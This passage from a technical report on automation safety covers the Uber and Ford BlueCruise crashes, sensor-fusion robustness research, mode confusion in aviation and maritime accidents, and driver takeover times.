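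After that second, the system would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the suppression, probably the best-known part of the case, mattered much less than the time the software had already spent reclassifying her, which was more than four seconds. When the suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from her and travelling at 43 mph. Under Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up, immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Uber later raised that limit to 20 metres per second cubed, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

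Volvo's automatic emergency braking could have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results may be optimistic because Volvo assumed that its sensors worked ideally. In a track test, however, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, found that the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly.

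The human operator was the remaining safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. It concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road, and it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had removed the second operator from its test vehicles about five months earlier, and it rarely checked the video from the operator-facing cameras.

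Uber then changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It ended the suppression and moved its own radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

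The tracking lesson applies to learned classifiers because a network may switch between classes when it encounters something unusual, even while its estimates of the object's position remain fairly steady. The path-planning software should keep the position estimates and treat the class as uncertain. More data would not necessarily have exposed the flaw in Uber's design. Its vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks.

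### Ford BlueCruise: radar without the camera

Uber's fear of false alarms is common in the car industry, and it also comes up in NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The report covers two crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, hit stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 mph. Neither the cars nor their distracted drivers braked, and three people died.

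The Philadelphia car recorded what its sensing software detected in the last two seconds. The software combined camera and radar data and scored its confidence in each detection from 0 to 5. Automatic emergency braking required a 5. At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, the software detected a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and to the right, probably a car that had just swerved around the stopped ones. It then detected no vehicle until 0.4 seconds before impact, when it registered a stationary vehicle 15 metres away with a confidence of 0.

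The camera system detected no threat at any point in this record, although an image it saved one second before impact shows the stopped car about 100 feet ahead. The NTSB concluded that the late detection most likely came from radar, and suggested that a radar-only signal may not have been enough to trigger emergency braking. The software requested a warning to the driver, but only in the last 0.2 seconds.

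Ford told investigators that sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stationary vehicles, and that needless sudden braking affects surrounding traffic. For this reason, its adaptive cruise control is designed to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. Ford would not have expected current radar-camera systems to reach the confidence level needed to brake in conditions like these.

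A consistency test would not have helped, because the camera gave no distance to compare with the radar's. The software needed an estimate of how strongly a missing camera detection indicated a clear road. Suppose a camera detects 95% of stopped cars by day but only 20% at night and at high speed. A missing detection is then good evidence of a clear road by day but very weak evidence in the night conditions, where the camera misses 80% of stopped cars. A rule that always requires camera confirmation would discard unconfirmed radar detections even in those conditions. But most radar reflections from stationary objects are harmless, so braking fully for each one would also be dangerous. When only the radar detects something, an early warning or a gentle reduction in speed may be a better response.

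The NTSB describes the collision-avoidance system's sensors, its confidence threshold and Ford's reasons for the design, but not how the software calculated the confidence score or whether a trained network produced the camera detections. The crash is therefore better evidence about rules for combining sensors than about learned perception. Those rules will have to improve in any case, because a US standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029 requires automatic braking to avoid stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph, including at night.

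### Training networks to tolerate bad sensors

Researchers can study how a fused network responds to faults by deliberately damaging its inputs. Most of the experiments below use nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded street scenes from Boston and Singapore. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more objects with fewer false detections.

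Kumar and colleagues tested BEVFusion without retraining it. It scored 68.5 with clean inputs, 65.7 with simulated dirt on the cameras, and 50.1 with lidar points removed. The network evidently relied much more on lidar than on the cameras. But with 90% of the lidar points missing, it found objects that a lidar-only detector missed, so it still made some use of the cameras.

Losing lidar completely can be far worse. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, found that the standard detectors they tested fell to 0.0 even though every camera still worked. A camera-only version of BEVFusion scored 35.6 in Kumar and colleagues' tests. The fused networks had learned to depend so heavily on lidar that they could not make use of the camera data when the lidar data was empty. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) also reports that such designs perform substantially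 worse when data from either sensor is missing, corrupted or noisy.

Zhang and colleagues added a second camera path that works out distances without lidar. They trained this path on cameras alone, then trained the whole system with both sensors in 50% of examples, only cameras in 25% and only lidar in 25%. Their best detector then scored 34.7 without lidar, and its performance on clean data also improved slightly. *MambaFusion* (2026) also drops inputs during training, with a probability of 15%.

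| Work | Fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Dirty cameras | 68.5 falls to 65.7 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Missing lidar points | 68.5 falls to 50.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | No lidar, standard detectors | 0.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | No lidar, with the new camera path and training | Up to 34.7 |
| *MambaFusion* | No cameras | Keeps 85.2% of its normal score |
| *MambaFusion* | No lidar | Keeps 67.3% of its normal score |

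Training with dropped inputs requires few extra resources and clearly works for missing sensors. But *MambaFusion* overstates the result when it says the remaining performance preserves "essential safety margins". An average score does not show which objects the network missed, and a network whose score drops by a third may have missed a pedestrian directly ahead of the car.

Missing data are also the easiest fault to recognise. *ModalPatch* (2026) drops each sensor at random in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases, and most of the standard detectors receive all zeros in place of the missing data. The bad sensor on Lion Air 610, by contrast, kept sending plausible readings. The nearest equivalent for a car is calibration drift, in which a sensor gradually shifts from its assumed position and everything it detects appears in the wrong place.

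*Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) tests sensor failure and calibration drift. It finds that adding a corrupted sensor can make a system perform worse than one good sensor alone, lowering a score for identifying objects in 3D scenes by 5 to 16 percentage points. Its proposed network estimates how reliable the camera features are and gives unreliable ones less weight. When a sensor failed, this network lost 1.2 points, while a comparison system lost about 5. Under calibration drift, it stayed 4.5 to 12.6 points ahead.

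Most faults in these tests affect one sensor at a time, but fog can degrade cameras and lidar together. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) applies heavy fog, snow and motion blur to both. According to the paper, many models cope with one bad sensor by relying on the clean one, which doesn't help when both are bad. Sensor data can also be poor for just one object, such as a distant car that returns few lidar points. *SARFusion* (2026) therefore chooses among camera, lidar and combined evidence separately for each object.

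The numbers inside these networks do not replace the missing voter. Zhang and colleagues' system calculates a value between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between its two camera paths, and a low value favours the path that works without lidar. They caution that this value is not a calibrated estimate of the lidar's reliability. Training adjusted it to improve detection, and raw lidar features also enter the network by another route. An investigator who found a value of 0.9 in a crash log could not interpret it as an estimate that the lidar was 90% reliable.

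### Unfamiliar inputs and calibrated uncertainty

A sensor can work perfectly and still send the network data that its training did not cover, such as an image of an overturned truck. Engineers call this an out-of-distribution input. A network trained to classify objects as vehicles, pedestrians or bicycles will still assign the input to one of those classes, sometimes with high confidence.

Several methods can detect such inputs. The simplest flags any object whose most likely class has a low probability. Another measures how far the object's features lie from those of the training examples. A third trains several networks and flags the objects on which they disagree. Uber's software produced a cruder signal of the same kind, because a classifier that changes an object's class several times in four seconds probably does not handle that object well.

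False alarms limit all these methods. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of images of familiar scenes would, at ten images a second, raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. A car cannot stop that often, but it could slow down a little or leave more space, especially if the alarm persists.

A network's stated confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the network is right. Of the objects that a calibrated network labels "pedestrian" with 80% confidence, about 80% are pedestrians. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that modern networks were often overconfident, and that a simple correction, fitted on data held back from training, removed much of the problem.

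Calibration is less reliable in new conditions. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) corrupted and shifted the test data and found that calibration worsened as the shift increased. Of the methods they tested, averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks was the most robust to these shifts. A team that calibrates its network on clear days may therefore get misleading confidence values in fog, when it most needs accurate ones.

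Overconfidence also undermines the consistency test. Suppose the camera software in the earlier example reports a standard deviation of 2 metres, but the true figure is 6. The radar correctly reports 4. When there is no real conflict, the test score averages (36 + 16) / 20, or 2.6. It exceeds the 1% threshold of 6.6 about 11% of the time, or roughly once a second at ten comparisons a second. Engineers would probably respond by raising the threshold, and the test would then miss some real conflicts.

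### Whether separate networks make the same errors

A team might run two or three separately trained networks and compare their outputs, as the A330 does with its computers. This helps only if the networks fail on different scenes. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared pairs of image classifiers and found that the more their training methods differed, the less their errors overlapped. Changing only the random starting values made much less difference than changing the training data or the task.

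More recent evidence comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. Driving networks may behave differently, but this result is a good reason not to assume that their errors are independent.

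A developer can measure how often two networks miss the same objects. If each network misses 100 of the same 10,000 labelled objects and their errors are independent, they should share about one miss. If they share 40, the second network adds much less protection than its individual accuracy suggests. The developer should repeat the count for night, rain and unusual objects, because the overlap can be low overall but high in the conditions that cause crashes.

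### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla deals with sensor conflict by relying on cameras alone. It began dropping radar from its cars in 2021 and has never used lidar in production models. In August 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued on X that lidar and radar make a car less safe because it is unclear which sensor to trust when they disagree with the cameras. He also said this was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways.

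Tesla has some technical grounds for its view. At a 2021 research workshop, Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, presented a case in which the car ahead braked hard and the radar repeatedly lost track of it, while the camera system followed it smoothly. In another case, radar reflections around a bridge made the car slow down unnecessarily. Tesla's supporters add that people drive with their eyes, and that a team with one type of sensor can concentrate on making it work well. *Perception Beyond the Visible* also partly supports Tesla's view, since it found that a system with a corrupted extra sensor can perform worse than a system with one good sensor.

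The main reply is that removing a sensor removes the disagreement without correcting the error. In the worked example, a camera-only car would place the obstacle at 80 metres with a standard deviation of 2 metres, with nothing to indicate an error. Adding radar would not make a system that combined its sensors well any worse, because the system could give useless readings no weight. Real networks do not combine sensors perfectly, but training them with some inputs withheld has already fixed some of the worst failures. Musk's point about highways is also out of date, because Waymo, whose cars use cameras, radar and lidar, began taking passengers on freeways in November 2025.

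Critics also point to conditions that affect every camera at once. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" driver assistance after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. These crashes do not establish that radar or lidar would have helped, or that Tesla's overall crash rate is higher. Benchmarks are also inconclusive. BEVFusion scored 35.6 with cameras alone and 68.5 with combined sensors, but it is an older research design and does not represent the best camera systems.

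In the BlueCruise crash in Philadelphia, radar apparently detected the stopped car when the camera system did not, which is the usual argument for having a second type of sensor. But the radar detected the car only 0.4 seconds before impact, and the software did not act on it. If a system brakes only when the camera agrees, its radar can prevent false alarms but cannot compensate when the camera misses an obstacle.

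Overall, the critics have the better argument. Tesla is right that a noisy sensor and a poor combining rule can make a car less safe. This is a good reason to leave out a particular radar that causes false braking more often than it prevents crashes, but a weak one to reject every other type of sensor. A company with recorded drives from cars that carry all three types could test this by replaying them with each sensor removed in turn and counting missed obstacles and unnecessary braking.

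## Mode confusion and controllers without declared modes

Even when the sensors are accurate, people can misjudge what the automation will do next, often because they are mistaken about its mode, the state that determines how it responds to a given input. On the Airbus A320, one knob sets either the angle of descent in degrees or the rate of descent in feet per minute, depending on the mode. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, describes an A320 that crashed while approaching Strasbourg in January 1992. The crew apparently wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees but selected 3,300 feet per minute. At a typical approach speed of 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is only about 800 feet per minute. In 1990, an A320 pilot at San Diego had made almost the same mistake, but the crew caught it in time.

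Mode confusion means acting on a mistaken belief about which mode the automation is in or what that mode does. Designers of hand-written automation can at least list its modes, but a trained network may have no such list.

### How a simple mental model goes wrong

A car's cruise control might have three states. In Off, the driver controls the speed. In Cruise, the system holds a set speed and brakes for slower traffic. In Override, the driver is pressing the accelerator and the system does not brake. Many drivers would have a mental model with only two states, off and on, in which the system resumes whenever they release the accelerator.

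| Event | Cruise control | Driver's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Driver presses the cruise button | Off to Cruise | Off to on |
| Driver presses the accelerator | Cruise to Override | Still on |
| Driver releases the accelerator | Override to Cruise | Still on |
| 60 seconds pass in Override | Override to Off | Still on |
| Driver brakes | Cruise to Off | On to off |

The driver commands four of these transitions. The system makes the 60-second one by itself, perhaps because its designers assumed that anyone who presses the accelerator for that long wants to drive. If a driver holds the accelerator down for 70 seconds to overtake a line of trucks and then releases it, the driver expects the car to brake for the next vehicle, but the system is off. The driver's simpler model was correct during every shorter overtake, so experience will have strengthened it.

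Engineers can find this problem before anyone crashes. They pair the machine's state with the driver's belief, start from "Off, off", and apply every possible event to each pair they reach. Here they reach "Cruise, on", then "Override, on", and then "Off, on", which is dangerous because the driver believes the system is on when it is off. Three states and two beliefs make only six pairs, so they can do this by hand. For a real autopilot they need a model checker, a program that explores every reachable combination and reports the sequence of events that leads to a mismatch between state and belief.

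Rushby (2002) described this method in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*. His main example was an incident on an MD-88 airliner. The crew had set a target altitude, and the autopilot had begun to level off. The captain then adjusted the climb rate, which cancelled the levelling-off, and the aircraft climbed through its assigned altitude. According to Rushby, designers should consider changing the design, the training or the procedures wherever the method finds a divergence.

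Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann (2002), in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, added the display and the user manual to the comparison and asked whether they give the user enough information to do the task. A cruise control that showed the same icon in Override and Off would fail their test, because the driver could not tell whether releasing the accelerator would restore the braking.

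The method also works on road vehicles. *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (Byrnes and Sturton, 2019) reports 52 transitions that did not properly communicate the system's state to the driver. It also reports 23 transitions for which the specification allowed more than one outcome, so two companies could follow the specification and build cars that behave differently. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines model checking with simulation to find such problems early in a design.

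The comparison can only find divergences from the mental model that the engineers wrote down, and real users' models vary. This limitation matters less if the engineers take the model from the training manual, because any divergence will then surprise even a user who has learned the manual perfectly.

### Mode awareness

Nadine Sarter and David Woods made mode awareness a distinct research subject. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), they used the term for a person's ability to track and anticipate what the automation does. Early systems changed mode only on command, but later ones also did so when the aircraft reached an altitude or approached a limit, so pilots had to follow these events as well as remember their own commands. In simulator studies with airline pilots, Sarter and Woods found that gaps in the pilots' knowledge showed up mainly in unusual situations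 when time was short.

Official counts probably understate how often mode confusion occurs. In a 1996 review of accident and incident reports for the FAA, a team of specialists identified lack of mode awareness as a factor in only 6% of them. Gawron quotes the team's explanation that it is difficult to report something one is not aware of.

### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that stopped controlling speed

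On 6 July 2013, a trainee captain was flying a Boeing 777 towards San Francisco under an instructor's supervision. Outside a simulator, he had never flown a visual approach in a 777 without electronic guidance on the descent path, and the aircraft was too high. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), he tried to descend faster by selecting "flight level change", an autopilot mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has set. Less than a minute earlier, he had set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that, so it began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

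Pulling the levers put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator on the case, explains that pilots of older models had to disengage the autothrottle to adjust the thrust temporarily, and HOLD removed that step. The display signaled the change for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. The trainee had not called out that he had selected flight level change, and the instructor was busy with the flaps.

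*Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports that the trainee believed the autothrottle would go back to controlling speed by itself, and would in any case add power if the aircraft became too slow. The 777 did have a "wake-up" function of this kind, and a simulator demonstration had "astonished" him. But according to a trade article from Informa Markets, the function worked when the autothrottle was fully disconnected and not when it was connected in HOLD, so a pilot who had switched off more of the automation would have had more protection.

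The crew came close to correcting the problem by accident. Each pilot had a switch for the flight director, which displays steering guidance. If both switches had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have resumed controlling speed and held the correct 137 knots. The instructor loosely followed an informal Asiana practice of turning both off and then his own back on, but the two were never off together. Boeing's manuals did not mention that turning both off had this effect on the autothrottle, according to NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a presentation from the investigation.

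The speed fell through 137 knots at about 500 feet with the engines still at idle. The instructor took about 17 seconds to notice that the speed was too low, and the trainee took at least 24. At 90 feet and 110 knots, the instructor called out "speed" and added full power, but the aircraft could no longer climb away. It hit a seawall, and three of the 291 passengers died.

NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* attributes the accident mainly to the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach. It says that the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described inadequately, also contributed. Better training alone might not have been enough, since one of Asiana's ground instructors told investigators that he had warned his students, including this pilot, about the exception to the wake-up function. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) accordingly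 asked the FAA for both better training and a review of how the 777 controls airspeed.

As on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, the crew expected the autothrottle to control the speed, but it left the engines at idle. Replacing the speed-control software with a trained network would not have prevented this, because the surrounding mode logic would still have determined when the network controlled the speed. Engineers can check that logic with Rushby's method.

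### Royal Majesty: a position estimate without satellites

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using heading and speed. Dead reckoning could not correct for the wind and current pushing the ship sideways. The ship drifted at an average of only about half a knot, but by the time it ran aground near Nantucket the following night, it was 17 miles off course. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

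NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) explains why nobody noticed the receiver's mode change for so long. When the receiver changed mode, it chirped for one second and displayed the small letters "DR" and "SOL". The officers spent most of their time at the bridge console, and the receiver was in the chart room behind it. The installer had not connected the loud external alarm that the receiver could trigger. The console kept showing the ship's position on a map exactly as before.

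The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot did not check that marking. The industry's data standard had no agreed way for a GPS receiver to report that it was using dead reckoning. Raytheon, which made the receiver, relied on the validity marking. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a receiver without satellite data to send empty fields or a position that stopped changing. Each company's design was reasonable, but the combined system treated a dead-reckoning estimate as a satellite position.

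The autopilot had an alarm for bad positions, which sounded if the GPS position was more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning position. After the cable came loose, both positions came from dead reckoning with the same compass and speed data, a common-cause failure that made them agree almost perfectly. The ship also carried a working receiver for Loran-C, a radio navigation system that used stations on land, but the autopilot could not compare its position with the GPS position.

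The officers' own checks had a similar flaw. They plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS. One officer saw a buoy on the radar when and where he expected the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and did not confirm by eye which buoy it was. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the one he expected. The next officer told the master he had seen the following buoy, but he had not. He also did nothing when lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead. A depth alarm might have warned him up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but the crew had left it on the setting for harbours.

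The NTSB blamed overreliance on the automation, along with poor training and design. It noted that the position alarm had sounded during earlier GPS problems, so the officers relied on it instead of checking the receiver's display. The system had worked reliably for three years, so they had little reason to check. A more dependable system can leave people worse prepared for its rare failures, and this probably applies even more to a car that drives well for months.

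### John S. McCain: losing track of who was steering

In a third case, the automation made no navigational decision. Early on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was entering the crowded Singapore Strait. The helmsman was having difficulty controlling both steering and engine thrust, so the commanding officer ordered a second sailor at the next console, the lee helm, to take over the thrust.

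During the transfer, the crew accidentally moved steering to the lee helm as well. The helmsman found that his controls had no effect and reported a loss of steering. According to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), steering was available throughout, but at the lee helm, where nobody was using it. The crew had been running the system in a backup manual mode that lacked the normal safeguard against accidental transfers, so one station could take control on its own.

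The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right to counter the current. Without that correction, the ship began turning left. The officers ordered the ship to slow, but the transfer had also separated the controls for the two propeller shafts. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* explains that the lee helmsman slowed only the left shaft, and the ship turned faster. A third station, at the stern, then took over the steering while set to 33 degrees left, which swung the rudder further left. The destroyer crossed in front of a tanker and the two ships collided, five minutes after the commanding officer's order. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

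Even a simplified description of this control system has 24 combinations of modes (3 × 2 × 2 × 2) if any of three stations can steer, either of two can control thrust, the shafts can be joined or separate, and the system can be in normal or backup mode. The written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between stations, according to the NTSB findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker. The NTSB also found that the touch-screen design made the errors more likely, and that an emergency override button on the console would have restored control and probably prevented the collision. The lee helmsman was on loan from a cruiser with a very different console. The Navy later decided to replace touch-screen throttles with mechanical ones, as Riviera reports in *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision*.

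The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to inadequate training and procedures. The finding about the missing safeguard is probably the most useful one for designers. If a transfer takes effect only when the receiving station accepts control and the other station releases it, one person's slip cannot move steering control to another station. This rule works equally well for transfers between a person and a learned controller.

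### What a mode is in a trained policy

In machine learning, a policy is a function that maps what a system senses to what it does. A policy network with no memory always gives the same output for the same input, so by the strict definition it has no modes. But two scenes that look identical to a driver can differ in thousands of pixels, and the network may respond to them differently, which to the driver is like a hidden change of mode. A network with memory can have modes in the strict sense, because its response to an image can depend on earlier inputs.

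*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a driving network that steered left, correctly, for one image of a road, but right, into a guardrail, for a slightly darker version of the same image. That network was small by current standards, and newer ones are probably less sensitive to such small changes, but they still have no written rule that tells an investigator where the steering decision will switch.

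Other regimes come from patterns in the training data. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019) trained networks to imitate human driving in a simulator. In the examples, a stationary car nearly always stayed still in the next moment, because it was waiting at a light or in traffic. The networks learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so a car that stopped sometimes failed to start again. In effect, these cars had a "stopped" mode that nobody had designed.

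Engineers cannot remove such regimes just by requiring the network to respond smoothly. Suppose an obstacle lies in the middle of a lane, and half the drivers in the training data pass 1.5 metres to the left of it and half 1.5 metres to the right. The average of these paths goes straight into the obstacle. A good policy has to choose a side, so at some point moving the obstacle a centimetre must change the choice. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Feng and colleagues, 2023) shows a robot arm that learned to go around either side of a block and commits to one side on each attempt. The switch is desirable here, but a person nearby still needs to know which way the arm will go.

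Researchers can sometimes recover the hidden states. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Greydanus and Fern (2019) converted trained game-playing networks with memory into state machines. A perfect policy for Pong needed only three memory states and ten distinct observations. An engineer could compare a machine of that size with a user's mental model by hand. But Pong is far simpler than a city street, and a state machine extracted from a driving network may leave out the rare behaviour that matters most.

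A more practical approach is to vary one condition in small steps and look for sudden changes in behavior. Ford's adaptive cruise control, for example, ignores stationary vehicles above a certain speed. A tester who did not know this could discover it by simulating an approach to a stopped car at every whole speed from 30 to 80 mph, which takes 51 runs. The same test works on a trained network, but only for conditions that somebody thinks to vary. Testing every combination of ten such conditions, with 51 values each, would take about 10¹⁷ runs.

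A software update can also move these boundaries without changing anything the user sees. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) found that a more accurate model can make a person and an AI system perform worse together if it makes new errors in cases the old model handled correctly. The users had learned when to trust the old model and kept applying that knowledge to the new one.

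### What drivers believe partial automation can do

Drivers often start with a wrong idea of what an automated system can do. In *What's in a name?* (2020), Eric Teoh of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) surveyed drivers about the names of five partial automation systems, all of which required the driver to supervise. For the name "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names.

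Owning such a car does not necessarily correct the belief. In a 2022 IIHS survey of regular users, 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise and 42% of those with Tesla's Autopilot said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, compared with 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Stated comfort may exaggerate what people do on the road. But the UK government's *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, an evidence review of partial automation, also found that misplaced trust reduced drivers' attention and responsiveness.

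Status displays do not reliably prevent mode confusion. IIHS researchers showed 80 volunteers videos of the instrument display in a Mercedes with partial automation. Most of those without training had trouble telling when lane centring was inactive. A short introduction to the icons helped many people recognise when it was inactive, but they often still could not explain why. A driver who does not know why the steering assistance stopped cannot predict when it will stop again.

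### A layer that declares the mode

One proposed remedy is to put a supervisory layer of ordinary software between the network and the person. This layer declares who is in control, what the system is attempting and when its performance is degraded. It has few states, and the designers write them down, so they can check them against a user's mental model using Rushby's method.

The three accidents suggest how a learned controller should present its messages. The Asiana aircraft and the Royal Majesty both displayed the correct mode, and the crews missed it. "HOLD" described the autothrottle's internal state, but "speed not controlled" would have given the pilots the information they needed. On the Royal Majesty, a message such as "no satellite signal, position estimated" should have appeared on the console beside the map. The NTSB also asked for alarms that continue until somebody silences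 them. But people can use only so much information. *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) describes the aim as reducing mode errors without burdening pilots with more system knowledge than they need.

A serious objection to this remedy is that the display may not match what the network is doing. A car might show "slowing for pedestrian" because a separate program detected a pedestrian while the car was slowing. The network may be responding to a shadow, and might not slow the car at all on a cloudy day. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes explanations that draw on the controller's internal workings from "rationalizations", which merely fit its output. A convincing rationalization could be worse than no explanation, because people may trust it over better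 evidence, as the Royal Majesty's officers trusted the map over the lookouts.

Newer driving models write out their reasoning before they plan a path, but this does not fully answer the objection. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that extra training improved the consistency between the model's reasoning and its actions by 37%. The gain is useful, but it means the two did not match reliably before the extra training.

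The objection has less force for some messages than for others. The supervisory layer can ensure that it correctly reports who is in control by passing on commands only from the party it names. It can detect some kinds of degraded performance directly, such as a failed camera or heavy rain, but it will miss problems that neither the sensors nor the network reveals. Intentions are the hardest to report truthfully. One solution is to have the network output a planned path for the next few seconds and let conventional software steer along it, so that the display shows the path the car is following. The layer can then check whether the car keeps to the path and how often the network changes it. An end-to-end network that outputs only steering and braking commands provides no such path, so another program would have to guess its intentions. For such a network, the display should show only who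 is in control and any known faults.

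## Handing control back to a driver or pilot

A handover is the transfer of control between automation and a person, in either direction. Handovers to a person at short notice are the riskiest, because they usually happen when the automation has just met something it cannot deal with. A display that correctly shows who is in control does not help a person who cannot take over in time.

### The stages of a handover

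Suppose a car using partial automation approaches a stopped vehicle while its driver is looking at a screen. The system has to detect that the driver needs to take over and send an alert. The driver then has to look up, understand the situation, and brake or steer while there is still enough road to avoid a collision.

A car travelling at 74.7 mph, the speed of a Ford in one of the crashes described below, covers 33.4 metres each second. The times in this table are invented but plausible, and the car brakes firmly, at 7 metres per second squared.

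| Stage | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the need | 0.5 s | 17 m |
| Alerting the driver | 0.3 s | 10 m |
| Regaining attention | 1.0 s | 33 m |
| Understanding | 1.5 s | 50 m |
| Acting | 0.5 s | 17 m |
| Recovering (braking to a stop) | 4.8 s | 80 m |
| Total | 8.6 s | 207 m |

The car travels 127 metres before it starts to slow. If its sensors first detect the stopped vehicle at 150 metres, only 23 metres remain for braking, and it hits the vehicle at about 63 mph. Partial automation depends on drivers watching the road, because a driver who is already watching can see the vehicle without an alert and avoid most of the delay before braking.

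A driver who looks back at the road may still miss a hazard or respond to it late. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people who briefly viewed driving scenes missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time when only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard. It also cites a simulator study in which drivers took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard after looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds. After glances shorter than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds and had no collisions.

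### How long drivers take

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the alert to the driver's first braking or steering. In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies. The mean times in these studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. Drivers were slower when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when the alert used sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.

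Drivers take over faster with practice, so experiments may underestimate takeover times on the road, where a driver may go months without a takeover. Urgency also makes a large difference. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked drivers in a simulator to take over when nothing was wrong, and the drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds. A later meta-analysis by Weaver and DeLucia (2022) confirmed that doing other tasks makes takeovers worse, especially tasks that use the same abilities as driving, such as vision. Giving drivers extra information during the takeover made no measurable difference.

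A mean of 2.72 seconds is the wrong figure to design for, because many drivers take longer. Suppose response times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail, with a median of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logarithm.

| Share of drivers who have responded | Time | Distance at 74.7 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 s | 84 m |
| 60% (the mean) | 2.8 s | 95 m |
| 95% | 5.7 s | 190 m |
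| 99% | 8.0 s | 267 m |

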